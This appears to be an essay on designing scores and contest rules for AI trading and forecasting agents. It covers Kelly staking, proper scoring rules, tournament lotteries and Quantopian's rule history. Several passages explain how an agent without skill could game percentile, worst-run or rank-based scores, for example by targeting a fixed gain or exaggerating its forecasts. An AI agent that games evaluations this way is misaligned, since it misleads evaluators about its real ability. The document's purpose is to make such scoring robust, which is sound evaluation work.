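A longer test helps only the cautious skilled agents. After 100 tosses, the 10th percentile is about $13,500 for the agent that stakes 10 percent and $6,600 for the one that stakes 20 percent. Scoring by a low percentile therefore also builds in a preference about risk, though it is harder to see than a value of $\rho$.

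An agent that knows which percentile the score uses can arrange its bets so that its losses don't affect the score. With fair bets, an unskilled agent can multiply its money by $g$ with probability $1/g$, as the ticket seller did. If it aims for $19,800, it succeeds 50.5 percent of the time, so its median is $19,800, far above the Kelly bettor's $12,231. In a five-run test, it can choose a safer target of $12,500, which it reaches in 80 percent of runs. Its reported median is then $12,500 in 94 percent of tests.

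A good score on the worst run is harder to get without skill, but still possible. An unskilled agent that aims for a 2 percent gain in each run succeeds in all five about 91 percent of the time, and its worst run then beats an idle agent's.

These scores are also noisy. Out of 50 runs, five should fall below the true 10th percentile, but the number typically varies by about two in either direction. With five runs, an evaluator can't estimate a 10th percentile. The worst run also tends to get worse as the evaluator adds runs. For the 20 percent bettor it is typically $5,436 in five runs and $3,624 in 50, so evaluators can't use it to compare agents with different numbers of runs. In KellyBench, every model had five runs, but the bottom three tied on their worst run because each had lost everything at least once.

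### Scoring the forecast instead of the bet

Another approach is to have the agent state a probability for each event instead of trading, and to score those probabilities. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) favour this approach in *Foresight Arena*, arguing that trading profit mixes forecasting ability with timing, position sizing and appetite for risk.

Their test uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If the true probability is $q$ and the agent states $p$, the expected score is

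$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The agent can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. For an event with a 60 percent chance, a forecaster who reports 60 percent expects a score of 0.24, while one who claims certainty expects a worse score of 0.40.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the agent's Brier score from the market price's Brier score. An agent that copies the market therefore gets exactly zero and needs real information to do better. They calculate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 with 80 percent probability takes about 350 predictions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes roughly four times as many. Even 0.02 is a large advantage, because an agent that knows the true probabilities would achieve it only if the market were typically wrong by about 14 percentage points.

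The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the outcome that occurred. When a bettor follows Kelly's rule at fair odds, the log growth of their bankroll equals their log score minus the bookmaker's. With the 60 percent coin at even money, an agent that states 60 percent has a difference of ln(0.6/0.5) = ln 1.2 after a win and ln(0.4/0.5) = ln 0.8 after a loss. Kelly's rule stakes 20 percent of the bankroll on this bet, which multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 after a win and by 0.8 after a loss.

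The five coin bettors in the first table therefore correspond to five forecasters who state probabilities of 50, 55, 60, 70 and 100 percent. Overconfidence of ten percentage points carries the same penalty as doubling the Kelly stake, and false certainty carries the same penalty as betting everything.

The Brier score penalises confident errors less severely, so a forecaster who is certain and wrong scores 1 and can recover. But with more than two outcomes, it also depends on how the agent divided its probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. In MacKay's example, Brazil wins a football match. A forecaster who said 50 percent for a win, 30 for a draw and 20 for a loss gets a better Brier score than one who said 55, 45 and 0, even though the second thought the win more likely. The log score ranks the second forecaster higher.

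A proper score also stops being proper if the reward depends on passing a threshold or finishing first. MacKay saw this in a football prediction tournament in his mathematics department at York. He was leading with a few games left, so he replaced his calculated probabilities with more cautious ones to protect his lead. The new probabilities were almost exactly the bookmakers', which the colleague in second place had been submitting throughout.

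### Forecasts that change

Agents often revise their forecasts during a test, and an average of Brier scores ignores the order of the revisions. Beuoy (2026), in *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, proposes giving each forecaster a bankroll and having a program place Kelly bets between them based on their forecasts, at odds that balance the wagers. When no earlier bets are outstanding, those odds correspond to the average forecast, weighted by bankroll.

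In his example, Bob and Alice forecast a basketball game at the start of each quarter. Bob gives the home team 80, 50, 50 and then 80 percent, while Alice gives 50, 50, 80 and 80. If the home team wins, their average Brier scores are the same. In the betting contest, though, Bob loses $9.45 of his $50 to Alice, because both times he changes his forecast, he moves to a probability she has already given. The game's result doesn't affect his loss, since both end on the same forecast and their bets cancel out.

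A forecaster's share of the money can also serve as the probability that its model is the correct one, updated by Bayes' rule. In Beuoy's simulations, this method was generally better than mean Brier or log scores at telling a correct model from an incorrect one. The forecasters never choose a stake, so they can gamble only by misstating their probabilities.

### One staking rule for everyone

Evaluators who want a result in money can apply the same staking rule to every agent's forecasts. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) bet an imaginary $1 on every market in a set of 1,367 events, choosing whichever side the model's probability made more attractive. GPT-5 did best of the five models they highlight and got back 94 cents per dollar. Grok-4 was second by Brier score but fourth by return. The returns were uncertain by 4 to 10 cents either way, so the difference in rank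 may be due to chance.

With a fixed $1 stake, an agent can't gamble by exaggerating its forecast, because the forecast determines only which side it bets on. But the rule also loses information about how far the forecast is from the price. At a price of 50 cents, forecasts of 51 percent and 90 percent lead to the same bet.

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, study rules that stake more when the forecast is further from the price. One of them buys $2(p-b)$ contracts at price $b$, each of which pays $1 if the event happens, and bets against the event if the number is negative. With $x$ as the outcome, the profit without trading costs is

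$$2(p-b)(x-b) = \left[(b-x)^2-(p-x)^2\right] + (p-b)^2$$

The part in brackets is the agent's advantage over the market in Brier score. The last term is never negative, so an agent that beats the market on expected Brier score also has a positive expected profit. Gu and colleagues prove that every proper score has a matching staking rule with this guarantee.

The last term can also produce a profit without superior accuracy. If the price is 50 cents, the true chance is 60 percent and the agent forecasts 90 percent, its forecast is worse than the market's, but its expected profit is 8 cents. An honest forecast of 60 percent has an expected profit of 2 cents, and a forecast of 100 percent has one of 10 cents. Total profit under this rule therefore isn't a safe score, because an agent can exaggerate its forecasts to bet more. Gu and colleagues divide profit by the amount staked, so an agent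 gains nothing by moving all its forecasts further from the market price by the same factor. It could still improve its result by copying the market price everywhere except on its best bet.

The choice of staking rule greatly changed the returns on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. Stakes based on the Brier rule returned between 7 and 39 percent for the five leading entries, including two versions of GPT-5.5 whose forecasts were less accurate than the market's. On the same forecasts, Kelly staking lost essentially everything for four entries, while GPT-5.6 Sol made about 12 times its money. The uncertainty range for that figure runs from losing nearly everything to a gain of about two million times. Kelly's rule sizes bets as if the forecasts were correct, so a few overconfident ones are enough to ruin the account.

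Luck also affects returns when the betting rule is fixed. In a live trial, Gu and colleagues gave $200 to Gemini 3, which bet for 26 days using the Brier rule and earned a return of 80 percent. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24 percent.

### The skill that a forecast score hides

Forecast scores don't measure how well an agent chooses its stakes. The players in the coin experiment by Haghani and Dewey all knew the odds, so they would all have received the same forecast score, including those who went broke. Even simulated players who always bet the same share of their money on heads did better with some stakes than others. They had about a 95 percent chance of reaching the payout limit when they staked 10 to 20 percent, but roughly a 70 percent chance when they staked 5 or 40 percent.

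KellyBench shows the same gap between forecasting and betting. Grady and colleagues measured how much worse each model's log score was than the market's on the bets it placed. The shortfall was 0.016 for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 0.068 for Gemini and 0.080 for Kimi. Gemini forecast slightly better than Kimi but went broke more often. A forecast score would also miss Kimi's accidental bet on Burnley against Luton. Scoring each trade against random alternatives, as Wang did with shares, similarly tests what an agent chose but not how much it staked.

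An evaluator who collects both the agent's probabilities and its bets can also measure how well it sizes its stakes. The measure is the log growth that Kelly staking on the agent's own probabilities would have produced, minus the log growth the agent achieved. An agent that knows the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time but stakes 40 percent of its bankroll on each toss gives up 0.23 of log growth over ten tosses, all of it through bad sizing.

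The difference can also be positive. Claude Opus 4.6 lost its bet on Burnley against Manchester City, but it had staked only a quarter of the Kelly fraction, which saved it roughly 0.30 of log growth. Distrusting its own forecast was a skill that neither the Brier score nor a fixed staking rule would have measured.

This separation works only when the task consists of bets on events with clear outcomes. A vending agent has to bargain, order stock and set prices, and its probabilities would describe little of that work. The evaluator can still score such an agent by log growth, which lowers the score by about half the square of the relative spread when runs vary moderately. By this estimate, GPT-6 Astra's spread of 15 percent on Vending-Bench 2 lowers its score by 0.01, and Claude Opus 5's spread of 42 percent lowers its score by 0.09. Astra's higher average balance already puts it 0.33 ahead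 on the same scale, so replacing mean profit with log growth widens its lead slightly.

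## Can rankings and contest rules be redesigned so that gambling does not pay?

A prize for the highest log growth rewards fair bets, even though they do not raise expected log growth. Suppose a steady agent earns 5 percent in a run, while a rival with no edge risks its whole balance on fair bets that end with it either gaining 6 percent or losing everything. The rival's expected log growth is minus infinity, yet it finishes ahead 94 percent of the time.

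Ranking single runs by log growth gives the same order as ranking them by profit, because the logarithm rises whenever the balance rises. Contestants therefore have the same reason to gamble. Averaging log growth over several runs punishes ruin, but a trailing agent can still improve its chance of first place by making its average less predictable.

Forecast scores have the same problem. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 80 and 90 percent. If both report honestly, the first gets the better score only if the event doesn't happen, so by its own estimate it has a 20 percent chance of winning. If it reports 95 percent instead, it wins if the event happens, which raises that estimate to 80 percent. Real contestants do this too. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 basketball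 forecasting contest on the data-science site Kaggle, modelled his rivals' likely entries and the games, then looked for the submission with the best chance of a prize.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a forecaster that is far better than the rest can improve its chance of winning by understating its confidence, however many events the contest has. Suppose it knows that each of eleven events has a 90 percent chance, while its only rival always says 50 percent. If it reports 90 percent, it loses when fewer than eight events happen, which is 1.9 percent of the time. If it reports 70 percent, it loses only 0.3 percent of the time, although its expected score is worse. Two contestants will be roughly honest, however, if both think they can win and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts.

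Even when every forecaster is honest, the winner of a tournament may be far from the most accurate. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 forecasters answering 100 questions, with typical errors ranging evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. One-on-one, a forecaster with a 10-point error beat one with a 20-point error 92 percent of the time. But the tournament winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won.

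The best forecasters all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while the weaker ones' errors varied enough for a few to get lucky. For example, if every event has a 50 percent chance, someone who randomly says 40 or 60 percent has about a 15 percent chance of beating a perfect forecaster. With ten such rivals, at least one beats the perfect forecaster more than three quarters of the time. The effect weakened when even the best forecasters in the simulation made sizeable errors. Aldous also assumed that forecasters' errors were unrelated, but real forecasters tend to share evidence and be wrong in the same direction.

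### Spreading the prizes

Nutz and Zhang studied how dividing the prize money differently changes Seel and Strack's contest. Suppose ten agents start with $10,000 each and the top seven get equal prizes, so each agent starts with a 70 percent chance of a prize. At fair odds, this chance rises in proportion to the agent's balance and reaches 100 percent at $14,286, so no agent has a reason to aim higher. When only first place pays, the chance doesn't reach 100 percent until $100,000.

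The table, calculated from their formulas, compares four ways of dividing the prize money. The last column uses the slightly unfavourable odds at which a winner-take-all contest loses the most.

| Equal prizes for | Average highest balance, fair odds | Average fifth-highest balance, fair odds | Average loss, unfavourable odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First place only | $52,632 | $2,167 | 54% |
| Top five | $19,783 | $11,719 | 21% |
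| Top seven | $14,276 | $12,644 | 10% |
| Everyone but last | $11,111 | $11,025 | 2% |

More equal prizes reduce losses because agents stop gambling sooner. For an organiser who wants the fifth-best result to be as high as possible, paying the top seven is better than paying the top five. With only five prizes, agents aim for up to $20,000, and more of them lose most of their money trying.

These results apply to agents without an edge. If every agent has a small edge, the ordering reverses and a winner-take-all prize gives the highest average balance, because it keeps agents playing longer. Equal prizes also hide differences in skill near the top, since an excellent agent gains nothing by finishing above seventh place. An agent in eighth place near the end still has an incentive to gamble.

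### When only the best result matters

An organiser who will use only the best result should keep the winner-take-all prize. Nutz and Zhang prove that this prize gives the highest expected first-place result at any odds, even when gambling loses money on average. Their examples are competitions for a new product design or a building.

If ten agents search for a mathematical proof or a faster program by trying unlikely ideas, and nine fail but the tenth succeeds, the evaluator has what it wanted. This works when failed attempts use few resources, the evaluator can check the successful one, and the result keeps its value, as a proof does. A trading account that grew fivefold through luck is no use to someone deciding whether to hire the agent next year.

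Even then, winner-take-all may not be the best design if contestants have to pay to take part. In the race that Liu studied, giving the whole prize to the winner is best only when the organiser's budget is small.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. They therefore propose a lottery in which better forecasts have a better chance of winning.

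The organiser first gives each forecast a score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the squared error. Each of the $n$ forecasters starts with an equal chance of $1/n$, which the organiser then adjusts:

$$f_i = \frac1n + \frac1n\left(R_i - \bar R_{-i}\right)$$

where $f_i$ is the forecaster's chance of winning, $R_i$ is its score and $\bar R_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. The chances always add up to 1, and the organiser draws the winner from them.

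In the two-forecaster example, the first forecaster believes that the event has an 80 percent chance, and its rival says 90 percent.

| First forecaster's report | Chance of winning if the event happens | Chance if it doesn't | Overall chance, by its own belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Exaggerating no longer improves a forecaster's chance of winning. The forecaster can't affect its rivals' scores, so its chance is best when it maximises its own expected score, and under a proper scoring rule it does that by forecasting honestly.

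However, the lottery often picks the wrong winner. With $n$ forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed $2/n$, so even a perfect forecaster wins a ten-person contest at most 20 percent of the time. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Over 100 events, a perfect forecaster facing nine hopeless ones would win about 20 lotteries, and each rival would win about 9. With enough independent events, this version almost always picks the best forecaster.

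It can take a great many. Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, show that the number of events needed grows slightly faster than the number of forecasters. They suggest a single lottery that favours high scores more strongly:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{\eta S_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta S_j}}$$

Here $S_i$ is a forecaster's total score over all events, and $\eta$ sets how strongly that total affects the chance of winning. If $\eta$ is very small, everyone has almost the same chance, while if it is large, the highest total nearly always wins and forecasters again have an incentive to exaggerate. For any $\eta$ below 0.25, a forecaster is always better off keeping each report within $4\eta$ of its true belief. With $\eta$ at 0.01, that is 4 percentage points.

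The following figures, calculated from their proofs, show how many events are enough to guarantee a 95 percent chance that the winner's mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| Method | 100 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total wins, if everyone is honest | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| One lottery per event | 444,000 | 5.6 million |
| Single lottery favouring high totals | 166,000 | 212,000 |

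Fewer events may be enough in practice, but the improved lottery is still a poor choice for a test with a few hundred bets. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), no meaningful competition had ever used either kind, partly because organisers don't want chance to decide the winner.

Srinivasan and colleagues instead score each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasts, weighted towards those that proved accurate. A sensible forecast of 6 percent then gets a good score even if the unlikely event happens. On real forecasting data, their scores predicted later performance better than the usual ranking did. But they haven't proved that the method makes honesty the best strategy, and it could undervalue an agent that knows something nobody else does.

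### A lottery for trading accounts

The organiser of a play-money market could draw the winner at random, with each account's chance of winning proportional to its balance. Witkowski and colleagues point out that traders would then maximise their expected balance, as long as no money leaves the market. A mean-profit score creates the same incentive, so an agent with an edge should still stake everything.

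Their formula for $f_i$ works better for agents that trade in separate accounts, if the organiser can find a suitable score. Log growth won't do because it has no upper or lower limit, and they prove that, under mild conditions, no honest contest can rank forecasters correctly on an unlimited score. One alternative for an agent that ends with $w$ dollars is

$$R = \frac{w}{w+10{,}000}$$

This score is 0 for a ruined agent, 0.5 for one that still has its original $10,000, and never more than 1. Like the logarithm, it is concave, so a fair bet lowers an agent's chance of winning. On the last toss of the 60 percent coin, an agent with $10,000 gets the best chance by staking about $2,020, almost exactly the Kelly fraction. Holding different positions from the leader, which could help a team in M6, does not help here because an agent's overall chance depends on the average scores, not on whether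 they rise and fall together.

But if three agents finish with $30,000, $10,000 and nothing, their chances of winning first prize are 50, 37.5 and 12.5 percent, so a bankrupt agent could still win.

### How Quantopian changed its rules

Quantopian ran a website where the public wrote trading programs, and it used contests to find programs for its hedge fund. Its archived announcements show how it kept changing the rules as entrants found ways around them.

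In early 2015, Quantopian's contest ranked entries by six equally weighted measures. The leading program in February had done well while the American share market was rising, but it struggled in March, when it began trading real money and the market stopped rising. From April, Quantopian therefore added a seventh measure, which rewarded programs whose returns didn't follow the market. This discouraged entrants from simply betting on a rising market, but it also lowered the score of anyone who could predict the market correctly.

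Some entrants had also cheated. They submitted programs with a perfect record on past data, which is easy to fake, and then used several entries to make effectively random bets on live prices. If three independent entries each have an even chance of a good month, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. Quantopian disqualified these entrants and began multiplying each score by a measure of how closely live returns matched past ones. This rule can penalise a sound program whose returns change when the market changes.

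Quantopian's *July Contest Rules Update* dropped past results from the score and required every program to hold either both long and short positions or only cash each day. Entrants objected that the check was too crude. One entrant's program had almost no exposure to the market and a maximum drawdown of 0.5 percent, but the rule would exclude it because it hedged using funds that rise when the market falls. Another entrant pointed out that a program could pass the check by buying shares and shorting one of these funds, even though both positions would profit from a rising market.

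Entrants also found that they could improve their rank by taking hardly any risk. In the forum thread *Optimizing an algo to maximize contest score*, Tristan Rhodes counted five measures that depended on volatility and only three that depended on returns, with some depending on both. He asked whether he should cut his leverage to a tenth or even a hundredth. An entry in fifth place at the time returned 0.05 percent a year on past data.

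Quantopian's *Contest 38 Rules Changes*, from early 2018, required programs to keep more than 70 percent of their capital invested. For the next contest, Quantopian's *A New Contest is Coming* proposed leverage between 0.8 and 1.1, no more than 5 percent of capital in any one position, limits on exposure to the market and to each industry, and more prizes. The new score would add up daily returns divided by recent volatility, so it wouldn't depend on how other entrants did. These are rule announcements, so they can't show whether entrants took less risk afterwards.

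### Limits on leverage and positions

A leverage limit stops an agent from multiplying a bet with borrowed money, and a position limit stops it from risking everything on one outcome. Neither limit is enough alone, because an agent can hold 20 positions that all rise and fall together. Quantopian's industry and market limits address this problem.

A position limit also makes martingale betting much easier to detect. Suppose a martingale bettor has $10,000, starts with a $10 stake and can't stake more than $500. It can place stakes of $10, $20, $40, $80, $160 and $320, but not $640. Six losses in a row cost it $630, which it can't win back by doubling again. On a fair coin, only 21 percent of runs would get through 100 cycles without such a loss, compared with 91 percent when the agent can stake its whole bankroll.

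The same limit would hold back an agent with a large edge. On the 60 percent coin, staking 5 percent of the bankroll gives less than half the log growth of the 20 percent Kelly stake. The limit also hides skill at choosing stakes, because a cautious agent and a reckless one may both bet the maximum. There is little evidence on how such restrictions affect AI agents, since Alpha Arena ran each model only once in its cautious setting.

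Requiring a minimum investment prevents an agent from winning by doing almost nothing. But it also hides whether an agent can recognise when there are no good bets, and it would have limited the cash holdings that protected the agents in rta-bench-1 when the market fell in 2022.

### Hidden standings, unknown end dates and disqualification

If the standings are hidden, an agent that is behind can't calculate how much risk it needs to catch up. Hiding them removes hardly any useful information about the market, so it obscures little of the agents' skill. But in Seel and Strack's contest, players can't see the standings and still gamble, even the one in the lead.

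An unannounced end date prevents an agent from saving one huge bet for the last day, but it doesn't stop the agent from gambling earlier. In Liu's race, which ends at a random moment, the player who is behind still gambles. An unknown end date can also hide planning skill. A vending agent scored on its bank balance should sell off its stock before the year ends, but it can do this only if it knows the date.

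Disqualifying an agent that goes broke has no effect in a winner-take-all contest with one run per agent, since that agent wouldn't have won anyway. The rule has more effect if a test has five runs and going broke in any of them disqualifies the model. An agent that stakes everything on each of ten tosses would then almost never qualify, but the martingale bettor would still qualify 61 percent of the time. The rule could also disqualify a competent model for a single accident.

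The organiser could also stop agents earlier, for instance after they lose 20 percent of their starting balance. With ten agents betting at fair odds, the winner's average balance would fall from $52,632 to $18,526, because each agent has only $2,000 to gamble with. However, 77 percent of agents would still finish with a loss. The limit is also harsh on skilled agents that bet boldly, since an agent staking the Kelly fraction on the 60 percent coin would be stopped after the first toss 40 percent of the time.

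### Thresholds in place of ranks

A threshold rewards every agent that reaches a fixed score. This removes the incentive to beat rivals by luck, and the standard doesn't rise when more agents enter. But an agent just below the threshold has a reason to gamble. If the threshold is a 10 percent profit in one run, an agent without an edge can usually reach it, as the ticket seller did. If it is high enough to rule out luck, nearly all skilled agents will miss it too. A threshold also doesn't show which of the passing agents are more skilled.

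The most direct remedy is to reward each agent according to its own score, with no bonus for its rank or for passing a threshold. Witkowski and colleagues explain that contest organisers seldom do this with people because one large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. Neither reason applies when the reward is a number in a computer program. An evaluator can tell an AI agent that only its own log growth counts and train it on that score. The evaluator can still publish a leaderboard, as long as the agent's reward doesn't depend on its rank.
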